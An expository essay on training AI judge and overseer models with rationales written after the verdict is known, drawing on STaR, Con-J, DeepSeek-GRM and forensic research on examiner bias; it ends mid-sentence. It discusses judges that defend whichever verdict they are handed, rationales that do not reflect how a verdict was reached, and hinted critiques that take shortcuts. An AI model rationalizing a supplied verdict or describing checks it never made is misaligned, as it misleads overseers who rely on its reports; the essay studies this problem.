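# Rationales written after the verdict in AI oversight data, and what forensic research on examiner bias says about them

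## How written reasons get into oversight data, and when their author already knows the answer

An overseer model is a language model that judges, criticizes or monitors the outputs of other models. It might compare two answers to a homework question, look for bugs in code that another model wrote, or flag a software agent's next action as dangerous. Each judgment ends in a verdict, such as "answer 2 is better" or "this action is unsafe". Many overseer models also write a rationale, which gives the reasons for the verdict. They learn to do this partly from rationales that people or other models wrote.

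Some people who wrote those earlier rationales read the material, worked out what was wrong with it and then reached a verdict. Others received the correct verdict with the material and had to write reasons for it. Both groups can produce nearly the same paragraph, so the finished text does not show how a rationale was written. The worry is that the second group rationalizes, producing reasons that fit the verdict whether or not the evidence supports it. Forensic scientists have the same worry about fingerprint and DNA examiners. One of their remedies, sequential unmasking, has examiners record their interpretation of a crime-scene sample before they see the suspect's sample.

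### Why overseer models learn from reasons as well as labels

The most common kind of overseer gives no reasons at all. A scalar reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, and whichever answer gets the higher number wins. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, write the usual training rule as

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big)$$

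Here $q$ is the question, $a^+$ the answer that human labelers preferred, $a^-$ the other answer, $r$ the model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training pushes this probability up across the dataset. Ye and colleagues object that nobody can check a bare number and that the model easily picks up accidental patterns in the data. For example, if the preferred answers in training are mostly the longer ones, it learns to give longer answers higher scores.

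A generative judge writes its judgment in words instead. Developers train one in three main ways. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example judgments and makes it more likely to write them. Preference training shows it a better and a worse judgment of the same material and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgments, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward judgments more likely.

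In supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the rationale's wording is part of the training target, so the author's habits are too. In reinforcement learning, whether those habits are part of the target depends on what is rewarded. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge in their paper on *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's dataset of over 40,000 human comparisons. The prompt asked the judge to write an analysis before giving scores. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on how close those scores came to the human ones, so the analysis itself was not rewarded.

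*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits human experts' rationales into separate points and counts how many of them a model's own list of reasons recovers. In one case, a user had asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second set of ads and made four points: the first set left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the 100-character limit, and the second set left out an idea the user had asked for. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also picked the second set. o3 recovered three of the four points. o3-mini recovered none; it praised the emoji and credited the second set for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters.

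Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human points that the judge recovered from about 25% to 21%, whereas a reward that also counted matching reasons raised it to 37%. Verdict-only training also raised the proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from about 18% to 62%. Wang, Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model often picks the winner first. The correct label was not in the model's prompt, so a model can apparently learn to argue for a winner that it picked itself.

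It is less clear whether learning from reasons also makes the verdicts more accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that adding reasons to the reward raised scores by about four to six points, averaged over two benchmarks. But in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the forerunner of the larger NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found the reverse when they fine-tuned a judge to imitate human justifications. It scored 88.1 on the RewardBench benchmark, against 90.0 for a judge that learned only to name the better response. They warn that their data covered only about 6,600 tasks and that the justifications were free-form prose. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used reasons differently, as a checklist for scoring the model's own text rather than as text to imitate, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other.

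### Three routes to a rationale

A problem from the mathematics data of Ye and colleagues will serve as a running example. Soldiers are building a line 2,000 meters long. They average 350 meters a day for the first three days. How much must they build on each of the two days left? They have built 1,050 meters, so 950 remain, and the answer is 475 meters a day. Answer 1 sets up the right expression but subtracts incorrectly, getting 1,400 instead of 950, and concludes 700. Answer 2 gets 475.

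Con-J, the judge that Ye and colleagues trained, correctly picked answer 2. But in its rationale it wrote that answer 1 was "straightforward and accurate" and that answer 2 "offers a slightly simplified expression and the result is correct". A reader who saw only the rationale would have trouble guessing which answer Con-J had picked.

Let $X$ be everything the author examines, here the question and both answers. Let $V$ be the verdict that the dataset treats as correct, here "answer 2 is better", and let $R$ be the rationale. The terms to the right of the bar in a conditional probability are what the author sees, so $P(R \mid X)$ is the probability that an author who sees only $X$ writes $R$.

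A blind rationale is a draw from $P(R \mid X)$. The author gets the problem and the two answers, writes what they find, and may favor either answer or neither.

Blind-and-filter starts in the same way. The author writes a rationale together with a verdict of their own, $\hat V$, and afterwards a program keeps the pair if $\hat V = V$ and throws it away otherwise:

$$(R, \hat V) \sim P(R, \hat V \mid X), \quad \text{kept only if } \hat V = V$$

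The author never sees $V$, and the label is used only to select which texts to keep. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting how particular people will act, points out that this method works well when there are few possible outcomes, such as a choice between two answers. When the outcome is a free-form paragraph, almost no sample will match, so the method becomes impractical.

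A verdict-first rationale is a draw from $P(R \mid X, V)$, where the author already has the correct verdict while writing. When the author is a model, this is hinted sampling. Ye and colleagues told a model which answer was better and asked it for a rationale. They also ran the same prompt with the wrong answer labeled as better, to get bad judgments for preference training.

Filtering and hinting both yield rationales that end in the right verdict, and it is tempting to treat them as two ways to the same data. They differ, and Bayes' rule gives the difference. A rationale that survives the filter has probability

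$$\frac{P(R \mid X)\; P(\hat V = V \mid R, X)}{P(\hat V = V \mid X)}$$

The filter can only reweight texts that the blind author would have written. If the author always gives the wrong answer of 700 meters, the filter returns nothing. A hint can lead the author to write text that the blind author would almost never produce. That text may be a real account of the faulty subtraction, because the hint prompted the author to check it, or the author may have made it up to fit the hint. Most of the disagreement about verdict-first rationales is about how often each of these happens.

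The filter checks the verdict but not the reasons. Con-J's muddled rationale about the soldiers would pass because the verdict attached to it is right.

Developers often mix the routes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) lists hinted and non-hinted sampling as separate components of training one judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B. Zhu and colleagues describe STaR, an older method for producing reasoning data, in which the model first tries each question without the answer and is given the answer only if it fails. In a dataset built this way, the verdict-first rationales are concentrated on questions the model could not answer unaided, where invented reasons seem most likely.

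### Why the order on the page settles nothing

A rationale may have been written after the verdict was settled, even if it is printed first and so looks like the reasoning that led to the verdict. Ye and colleagues used a hinted prompt that specifies the rationale first and the better answer second, although the prompt already gives the model the better answer. When the model's reply did not fit the format, they prompted it again for the rationale alone and inserted that into the template.

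A rationale can also open with the verdict when nobody gave its author the answer. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were not told which response was better, but they had to begin their explanation by stating which one was, to keep the format uniform. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators had more freedom, 57.6% of the justifications stated the verdict only in the first sentence, 27.5% in both the first and the last, and 7.3% only in the last; the rest had no such statement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then rearranged the text for training so that the elaboration came first and the verdict last. A judge trained on the rearranged version is therefore trained on reasons that lead up to a conclusion, whatever the annotator actually did. Finding out what an author knew requires the prompt or instructions they worked from.

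### What it means for a rationale to track the evidence

An author who knows the verdict can still avoid rationalizing. Someone told that answer 2 is better can still do the subtraction and report it honestly. So labeling the route by which a rationale was written doesn't show whether it depends on the evidence. A rationale is evidence-tracking if its content would change when the relevant facts changed, and would not change when only the supplied verdict did. Both conditions can be tested, the first by changing the facts and the second by changing only the verdict.

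The first test changes a decisive fact but keeps the supplied verdict. If the soldiers' average is changed from 350 meters a day to 200 wherever it appears, they have built 600 meters, 1,400 remain, and the right answer is 700 a day. Answer 1 is then correct and answer 2 is wrong. A rationale that tracked the evidence would reflect this, even if the prompt still named answer 2 as the better one. Con-J's rationale contains no numbers, and it would fit the altered problem as well as the original. That is grounds for suspicion, but only a rerun on the altered problem would show whether the rationale tracks the evidence.

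In the second test, the soldiers stay at 350 meters and the author is told that answer 1 is better. The closing sentence may have to change, because the instructions require a particular verdict, but the findings should stay the same, since 2,000 minus 1,050 is 950 under either label. A model writes something different each time, so a proper comparison uses many samples and checks whether the factual claims in draws from $P(R \mid X, V)$ match those in draws from $P(R \mid X, V')$, where $V'$ is the opposite verdict. A blind author, who is given no verdict, passes this test automatically but can still fail the first one by writing boilerplate.

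The second test is arguably too strict. A careful expert's label is information, and a correct hint may lead an author to a real error that they would have missed under the wrong hint. Their true findings would then differ between the two conditions. It makes sense to treat evidence-tracking as a matter of degree, and to check whether any difference comes from real findings or invented ones.

Correctness and consistency are easy to confuse with this quality. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score rationales for both. Correctness covers factual errors and sound analysis, and consistency is whether the rationale favors the same answer as the verdict. Con-J's rationale about the soldiers got 2 out of 5 for correctness and 2 out of 3 for consistency. But a rationale can earn full marks on both and still fail the second test. For example, an author might explain the arithmetic perfectly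 when told that answer 2 is better, and defend 700 meters just as fluently when told the opposite. The good rationale is then correct only because the label the author was given was correct. An author can also follow the evidence and still be wrong, by honestly checking the subtraction but making a mistake.

Plausibility is a fact about readers. o3-mini's remarks on the Tips advertisements are plausible enough until someone counts the characters.

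Faithfulness is harder to distinguish from evidence-tracking. A rationale is faithful if it describes the process that produced the verdict. If an author is given the verdict and then does the sums honestly, the rationale tracks the evidence but is not faithful, because the verdict came from the label. A judge that always prefers the shorter answer, and admits it, gives a faithful rationale that ignores the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a reason that merely agrees with a choice: a customer orders orange juice, and the explanation is "I was feeling thirsty". Thirst fits the order, but it would fit water better. Their method hides the action and keeps the explanations that best help a model predict it. They caution that doing well on this test does not show that an explanation recovers the person's true reasoning.

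### What human annotators do first

Human annotators usually aren't given the correct answer, but they may still decide on a verdict before writing their reasons. The annotation guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference supply no correct verdict, but they suggest that annotators rate each response on five scales and then rank the two responses. Annotators justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and explain the ranking in 10 to 50. The instruction for the longer text is to explain "why you selected this rating", which implies that the rating has already been chosen. The ranking also has to agree with the helpfulness scores ("much better" requires a gap of at least two points), so the scores have probably determined most of the preference before the annotator explains it. However, the guidelines don't forbid drafting the reasons before settling on a score, and some annotators may well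 work that way.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each response and then chose among seven options, from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other, plus one for cases where neither response was valid. They also wrote a justification for their choice. The paper does not state whether they wrote it before or after choosing, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe the guidance on how to write it as minimal.

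An annotator who rates first and explains second falls between the routes. Their rationale is blind to the dataset's verdict $V$, but they know their own verdict $\hat V$ and may be defending it. This is a milder problem than being given a verdict, because $\hat V$ came from their own reading of $X$, but it still makes human reasons an imperfect standard. Wang, Liu and colleagues graded o3 and o3-mini with a checklist drawn from HelpSteer3 rationales, so a model that matches it has matched what people wrote when asked to justify a score, which may not be everything that influenced them.

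Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then filtered the human reasons as well. Three to five people judged each HelpSteer2 task, and the overall preference was the rounded average of the three closest judgments. To get one justification per task, the researchers picked at random among the annotators whose own preference equaled the overall one, which left 6,618 of 24,698 justifications. This is blind-and-filter with people writing the reasons and their consensus as $V$. If only one annotator noticed a real flaw and voted accordingly, the smaller set leaves out that annotator's description of it.

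## The case for writing reasons with the verdict in hand

If a filter keeps only rationales with the right verdict, any comparison the model misjudges on every attempt drops out of the training set. The remaining items are ones the model could already judge, and training on them is poor preparation for an overseer that has to catch subtle bugs or one bad step in a plausible proof. The main argument for verdict-first rationales, and a good one, is that supplying the verdict brings the hard items back. An author who knows the verdict also has a better idea of where to look, and far more verdicts are available than expert reasons.

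### Rationalization as a training step

The idea is older than its use in overseer models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, GPT-J, on its own reasoning. When the model failed a question, they gave it the answer and had it try again, a step they called "rationalization" without meaning any criticism. If the new rationale reached the supplied answer, they removed the hint and added the rationale to the training set with the successful unaided ones, as if the model had produced it without help. They then retrained the original model on the full set and repeated the process.

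Without the hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from its failures. On CommonsenseQA, a five-choice quiz about everyday situations, adding hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% and the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. Only half of the increase in usable questions came from hinted rationales, which covered 8.5% of the questions. The model solved another 78.2% unaided, 8.5 points more than in the run without hints, so practice on hinted rationales seems to have carried over to other questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, but hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of the questions there and so had little chance to help.

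An alternative is to sample more attempts until one succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the sampling more random and got worse models. The extra attempts reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written working degenerated into nonsense. Sampling many random attempts and keeping those with right answers therefore also lets in bad reasoning. The problem is worse for judges choosing between two answers, because a random guess passes the filter half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and leave open how to remove them.

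There is also a formal version of the defense. If an author who knew $V$ could draw from the same distribution as blind-and-filter, a hint would just be a faster filter. Real hinted authors draw from $P(R \mid X, V)$ instead, and the correction for the difference is, up to a constant for each item, the weight

$$w(R) = \frac{P(R \mid X)\; P(\hat V = V \mid R, X)}{P(R \mid X, V)}$$

Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating hinted rationales as samples from a substitute distribution. A rationale that the model would write only with the hint would then get a weight near zero, but STaR applies no such weight. A defender can reply that the whole benefit comes from leaving it out. On an item that the model always gets wrong, the unaided model would almost never write the correct analysis. The weight would discard that analysis along with the fabrications, because it measures how unusual a rationale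 is for the model, not whether it is true.

STaR with its hinted step is still a standard baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) compares against it but describes it as often damaging calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### The answer key

A teacher marking the problem about the soldiers' line has an answer key that gives 475, so she sees at once that a student's answer of 700 is wrong and looks for the mistake. Without the key, she would have to solve the problem herself and might make the same mistake. Nobody thinks the key corrupts her comments. "You wrote 1,400 where you should have 950" is true whether or not the key led her to check that step.

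The analogy is good, but it makes hinted sampling look better than it is. An answer key contains the answer to the problem, whereas a hint such as "answer 2 is better" contains only the grade. The rationale's author still has to work out or guess whether answer 2 won on arithmetic, completeness or presentation. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* reports that reference answers reduce its judge's weakness on tasks with checkable solutions. That supports giving a judge more evidence about the problem, which is not quite the same as giving it the verdict.

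The analogy also assumes that the answer key is right. Ye and colleagues give an example where the question is what date fell 30 days before August 12, 2021. Answer 1 is July 13 and answer 2 is July 12. Con-J picked answer 1, which the table marks as incorrect. But 12 days before August 12 is July 31, and 18 days before that is July 13, so Con-J was right and the label appears to be wrong, even though a second annotator verified the labels in this data. A wrong label like this can add false reasoning to hinted data, because an author given the hint would have to explain why July 12 is the better answer. If a blind author always got the date right, the filter would just drop the item.

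The scarcity of good reasons is harder to dispute. Ye and colleagues had about 220,000 labeled comparisons across creative writing, mathematics and code. When they later paid graduate students to grade finished rationales for 100 mathematics items, each item took about three minutes. At that speed, one person would need roughly 11,000 hours to grade the full set, and writing reasons from scratch is surely slower. Paying people doesn't guarantee good reasons either. In a small test by Zelikman and colleagues, crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR model's rationales to human-written ones. The researchers took this as evidence that good rationales are hard to get from people, and said explicitly that it was not a sign that GPT-J reasoned at a human level.

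### Con-J, step by step

Con-J puts these arguments into practice. For each comparison, Ye and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for eight judgments without a hint, one with a correct hint and one with an incorrect hint. A program labeled judgments with the right verdict as positive examples and those with the wrong verdict or no clear verdict as negative ones. The eight unhinted judgments could supply up to four positive-negative pairs, and the two hinted judgments supplied one more.

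They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, whose loss is

$$\ell = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\eta \log \frac{\pi(j^+ \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^+ \mid p)} - \eta \log \frac{\pi(j^- \mid p)}{\pi_0(j^- \mid p)}\right)$$

Here $j^+$ and $j^-$ are the positive and negative judgments, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the pairs count. The loss falls as the positive judgment becomes more likely relative to the negative one, compared with the original model. The prompt $p$ is the ordinary one without a hint, so the model learns to produce judgments from it that it earlier wrote with a hint.

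The percentages below are the shares of comparisons on which each version picked the answer that people preferred.

| Version of Con-J | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Preference training without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Verdicts only, no rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Full method, with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

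Hints added 11.1 points on creation and 7.6 on math. The 1.9-point gain on code was not statistically significant. The first two gains are large, but hints changed the amount of data as well as its kind. When all eight unhinted judgments of an item favor the same answer, they usually yield no pair, and the item is dropped. The version without hints therefore had fewer items to learn from. A fair test of the hinted rationales themselves would match the two versions for items and pairs. A developer with a fixed set of labels might not care about this distinction, since hints make more of the labels usable.

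The ablation's verdict-only row fits the case for hinted rationales less well, because a version that wrote no rationales was about as accurate as the full method. Each hinted pair contains a right verdict and a wrong one, and that contrast alone may have produced the gain. The ablation is good evidence for using every label, but it does little to show that the hinted reasons were any good.

An experiment with deliberately biased data gives better evidence that the reasons help. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the preferred answers in a mathematics training set with a list that restated their content, so that length predicted the label. They then tested judges trained with and without rationales on ordinary comparisons. When the better answer was the same length as the worse one or shorter, the judge with rationales was right 58.7% of the time, against 47.1% for the judge without. When the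 better answer was longer, the judge without rationales did better (83.0% against 68.0%), as expected if it had learned to prefer length. Training on reasons seems to have made the model rely less on the accidental pattern, even though hinted sampling helped produce those reasons.

The quality of the reasons may matter too. In a pilot study, Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to split positive judgments into two groups of 3,181, one with top marks for correctness and consistency and one with lower marks. A judge trained on the better group reached 67.6% accuracy, and one trained on the other group reached 64.3%. The better rationales may also have come from easier or clearer items, so the writing may not explain the whole 3.3-point gap. Still, the result gives defenders a practical answer to critics, which is to keep the hints and grade the rationales.

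### Con-J's warning signs

Ye and colleagues scored rationales from six stages of training, from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs. As the model's accuracy rose, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. The drop in consistency was small by human grading, from 2.91 out of 3 for the untrained model to 2.87 for Con-J. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels, which carry only a binary preference, improved the model's verdicts faster than its reasoning.

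When GPT-4o gave a low consistency score, Con-J's verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. In most of these cases the rationale was vague or criticized both answers, and it seldom argued outright for the losing answer. A noncommittal rationale could be useful as a sign that the judge is unsure. Ye and colleagues lean toward this view and suggest training the model to flag cases it finds difficult. Even so, the judge did better than chance in these cases, on grounds that its rationales do not give.

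A deeper difficulty is that the hinted prompts for the right and wrong answers are identical except that the answer numbers are swapped. The method works only if the model will argue for either side on request, and the prompt for the right side includes no instruction to check anything. If the model can defend 700 meters as readily as 475, its defense of 475 gives little reason to think it did the subtraction.

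This symmetry offers an argument for the practice. An author who defends 700 meters in detail has to misstate a subtraction, while one who defends 475 can be accurate. Training on the pair would then teach the model to prefer the account that holds up when checked. The argument is plausible for detailed rationales but fails for vague ones, because "the first answer is clearer and more complete" works equally well for either side, and the two judgments then differ only in their verdicts.

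### DeepSeek-GRM and the shortcuts

DeepSeek-GRM-27B writes its own principles for the case at hand, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. To prepare its first round of training data, the researchers sampled three judgments per item, discarded those that ranked the wrong response first, and dropped items as too easy if all three judgments were right. The model rarely succeeded within three tries on some of the remaining items, so the researchers added one hinted attempt per item, with the best response named in the prompt, and rejected it only if it was still wrong.

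*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* reports that the hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, but doesn't count how often. This observation fits the earlier worry, since checking an answer takes the most work on reasoning tasks, and knowing the verdict therefore saves the most effort there.

Despite the shortcuts, hinted judgments raised the model's scores both on their own and when added to unhinted ones, though unhinted judgments helped more. Averaged over several benchmarks, the model scored 66.1 with neither kind, 67.4 with only hinted judgments, 68.0 with only unhinted ones and 68.8 with both. As with Con-J, the amount of data also differed between these conditions.

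Because of these shortcuts, the researchers continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model judges without a hint and the label only determines the reward. That raised the score to 69.9. Hints may still be useful, though, because reinforcement learning has the same trouble with hard items. The algorithm they used compares four attempts at an item and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all four are wrong, they get the same reward, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the label. Training first on hinted judgments might help the model get at least one of the four attempts right on some of these items, which is perhaps the most defensible use of such judgments.

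### Hints against more sampling

In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model and a critic model on the same 707 comparisons, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The judge receives a question and two responses and writes its reasoning and a verdict. The critic also receives the verdict and writes only the reasoning. The judge goes first on each new item. If it is right, the critic writes reasoning for the wrong verdict as the bad example in a pair. If the judge is wrong, the critic writes reasoning for the right verdict as the good example. The pairs are then used for preference training.

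This method uses hints more carefully than Con-J does, because the judge is trained to imitate verdict-first reasoning only where it failed unaided. Elsewhere, the good example is reasoning the judge wrote without seeing the verdict. But if the judge is right most of the time, the critic's text will usually be the bad example, and the judge could learn to avoid the critic's style rather than its errors. Both models learned from the same 707 examples, so their styles are probably similar enough to limit this.

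In an earlier version of the paper, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) also compared the critic with heavy sampling from the judge alone. With a Llama model as the starting point, the critic's pairs gave 83.2 on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and sampling gave 81.2. With a Qwen model, the scores were 83.3 and 81.7. This is closer to a direct comparison than Con-J's ablation, and hints gave scores about two points higher. Reinforcement learning without supplied verdicts did slightly better than either method, at 84.1 with Llama and 85.3 with Qwen.

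*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared blind and verdict-first rationales by training judges to imitate each kind. Judges that imitated filtered blind rationales scored 67.4% on held-out comparisons from the training domain, no better than the untrained model's 67.75%. Judges that imitated verdict-first rationales did much better, matching the 73.9% scored by a method that used preference training. This strongly supports writing reasons with the verdict in hand in the training domain, but the same judges fell below the untrained model on a broader benchmark. The gain was also much larger than in Con-J, where imitating correct judgments, some of them hinted, added only about one or two points. The models and datasets differ, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical.

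### Errors the author planted

All these methods give the author a verdict, but the author still has to find the flaw. An author who planted the flaw is much better placed to explain it. If someone takes a correct solution to the soldiers problem, changes the line "2,000 − 1,050 = 950" so that it gives 1,400, and carries the error through to a final answer of 700 meters a day, they know which line is wrong, what it should be and how it affects the result. They can write the critique from what they did instead of reconstructing the error.

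Usually, an author writing after the verdict gets the label and looks for a reason to justify it. With a planted error, the reason comes first: the solution is labeled worse because someone broke a particular line. A critique that points to that line comes close to passing both tests for evidence-tracking by construction. The complaint does not apply to the unedited solution, so it depends on the decisive fact. The record of the edit would also stay the same if the author were given the opposite label.

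Planting an error also makes rationales checkable. A program with a record of the edit can check whether the judge pointed to the broken line as well as whether it picked the right answer, so a lucky guess with a vague explanation no longer passes. Developers already make preference pairs synthetically, as Mahan and colleagues note, and where one answer is an altered copy of the other, recording the alteration would take little extra work.

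The author knows about only the planted flaw, however. The original solution may contain other mistakes, and the edit may be harmless, for instance if it is in code that never runs. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make naturally, so a critic could learn to spot tampering while remaining poor at finding natural errors. Finally, the approach requires something that an edit can make wrong. Ye and colleagues' creative data includes a choice between two titles for a paper on rural revitalization, where the judge praised one for its "broader applicability". It is hard to see what edit would make the other title wrong.

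Critiques of planted errors are safer if they state the flaw and the evidence for it without describing how the writer found it. The writer can truthfully say, "The subtraction in the second step should give 950." But if the writer planted the error, "I checked each step and noticed that the subtraction was off" describes a search that never happened. A model trained on true findings paired with invented searches may learn what errors look like without learning how to look for them.

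## The case for recording the evidence before the verdict is known

Knowing that answer 2 is better can help a reviewer find a mistake in answer 1, but it can also lead them to see one that isn't there. Forensic scientists have worked out in some detail how this can happen to honest examiners, and many conclude that examiners should write down what the evidence shows before learning which result others expect.

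### How an expectation becomes evidence for itself

The argument starts with data that people can read in more than one way. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, gives the example of three symbols in a row, the middle of which could be a B or a 13. Readers who start with the A on the left see A, B, 14, while readers who start with the 14 on the right often see A, 13, 14. DNA from a crime scene can be just as ambiguous, because it may be old, scarce or a mixture from several people. Krane, Ford and colleagues quoted the forensic scientist Peter Gill on this point when they defended the method they had proposed in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). Gill said that ten colleagues shown the same mixture would probably give ten different answers. Text can also be judged in more than one way. The judge that praised a paper's title for its "broader applicability" could have called the same breadth vague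 if it had favored the other title.

When evidence is ambiguous, examiners tend to interpret it as they expect to. Dror explains that expectations guide what people attend to and how they interpret it, often without their noticing. Examiners may also have a motive to reach a particular answer. *The relevance principle from a causal perspective* (Gebharter and Sikorski, 2026) quotes the criminologist William Thompson on a fingerprint examiner who learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. The examiner wants to be right, and the identification makes a match look like the right answer. Gebharter and Sikorski find this plausible but note that nobody has established the mechanism in detail.

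The reasoning becomes circular when an expectation produces a reading of the evidence and the examiner then cites that reading as support for the expectation. This happened at the FBI after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. Spanish police had sent images of a fingerprint from a bag. A database search returned Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon, as a candidate, and three FBI examiners identified the print as his. It actually came from a man named Daoud. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the error in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*.

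The first examiner had charted 15 features that the trace seemed to share with Mayfield's print. Ten were real features of the trace, and other examiners later used them to identify Daoud. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. When the investigators and their consultants looked at the trace alone, they found little or no support for those five. They also found no evidence that the examiner had noticed them before he saw Mayfield's prints, and none was among the seven features he had encoded for the database search. He apparently saw them in blurred parts of the trace because they were visible in Mayfield's print, and then counted them as evidence that the trace was Mayfield's.

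Circular reasoning was only one cause of the error. The similarity of the ten real features, which the Office of the Inspector General called extraordinarily rare, also misled a fourth expert, whom the court had appointed. The five imaginary features made this coincidental similarity look even stronger. Still, the investigators concluded that the examiners could have avoided the mistake by following accepted procedures more rigorously.

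This can happen without bad faith. The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* warns that this kind of bias can work below conscious awareness, so examiners can't tell by introspection whether it has affected them. Dror adds that trying hard to be unbiased doesn't work and can make the bias worse. He also doesn't think experience protects people, since experts bring more expectations to a case than novices do. If that is right, warning reviewers about the bias and asking them to be careful will not solve the problem.

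### What a report is worth when its author knew the verdict

Reasons that someone reached in this way can still be true. The trouble is that a reader learns very little from them. Take a set of answers of which half are bad, with invented numbers throughout. A blind reviewer reports an error in 90% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is bad after such a report, $R$:

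$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid R)}{P(\text{good} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{bad})}{P(R \mid \text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. It turns even odds into odds of 4.5 to 1, so there is an 82% probability that the answer is bad.

Now suppose that someone tells another reviewer beforehand that every answer is bad. This informed reviewer reports an error in 95% of the bad answers and 90% of the good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reported error raises the probability that an answer is bad from 50% to only about 51%. Yet the informed reviewer misses fewer real errors than the blind one. Anyone who compared the two on bad answers alone would prefer the informed reviewer and would not notice that this reviewer also reports errors in nearly all the good answers.

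In practice, the supplied verdict is usually right, so it is itself evidence. Suppose labelers mark 90% of bad answers and 10% of good answers as bad. A "bad" label then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a reader who sees only the label should be 90% sure that the answer is bad. Adding the informed reviewer's report raises this to 90.5%, while adding the blind reviewer's report instead would raise it to 97.6%, provided the blind reviewer and the labelers don't tend to make the same mistakes. So the verdict in a training example with a verdict-first rationale may well be right, but the rationale adds almost no reason to believe it.

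However, the reader learns more when the informed reviewer finds no error despite the hint than when the reviewer complains. This happens with 5% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, so it lowers the probability that an answer is bad from 50% to 33%. Hinted sampling tends to discard these cases, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) describes a hypothetical murder case with the same structure, closely based on a real one. Police saw a man running from a park with the victim's blood on his clothes. He says that he only witnessed the stabbing and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the city's population. A defense consultant reports that blood at the scene contained an unknown DNA profile that is very rare in most populations but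 much more common among Samoans.

How much to believe the defendant's story depends on whether he knew about the DNA report when he told it. In Mortera and Thompson's model, a guilty defendant has a 5% chance of blaming a Samoan if he hasn't heard of the report, and is certain to blame one if he has. If the killer really was Samoan, an innocent defendant will say so in either case. The story therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a Samoan killer over the defendant if he didn't know about the report, and of 1 if he did. If he knew, the DNA report still counts in his favor, much as a good label remains informative, but his story adds nothing to it.

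A respectable objection is that the order in which evidence and conclusion were recorded may not matter. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters if a theory came before or after the facts that support it. John Stuart Mill thought the difference was merely psychological, and his side of the debate holds that the logical relation between theory and evidence is what counts. Mortera and Thompson agree that timing does not always matter. For example, any reader can redo the subtraction in the soldiers problem, whatever the rationale's author knew.

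The objection holds for reasons that a reader can check and does check. The likelihood-ratio argument applies when a reader takes the reviewer's word for something, so it matters most for claims that are difficult or impossible to check, such as "This function will probably fail under heavy use" or "the second reply sounds evasive". It also applies to arithmetic that nobody redoes.

### Which information the task requires

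Examiners need some information to do their work, so someone has to decide what they may see. The National Commission on Forensic Science uses task relevance as the test. Information is task-relevant if an examiner needs it to draw conclusions about the question at hand, from the physical evidence under examination, by an accepted method. Information that supports the conclusion in some other way is task-irrelevant, even if it is true.

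The surface a fingerprint came from is relevant to the examiner's comparison, because a curved surface can distort the print and explain small differences from the suspect's. A confession is not relevant to the comparison, even though it may be an excellent reason to believe that the suspect left the print, because weighing it takes no skill in comparing fingerprints and is the jury's job. The commission says the same about a DNA match, and even about another examiner's finding that the suspect touched a different object at the same scene.

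There is also a formal version. With $H$ for the hypothesis, $E$ for the evidence that the expert must analyze and $I$ for some further information, Gebharter and Sikorski write the test as

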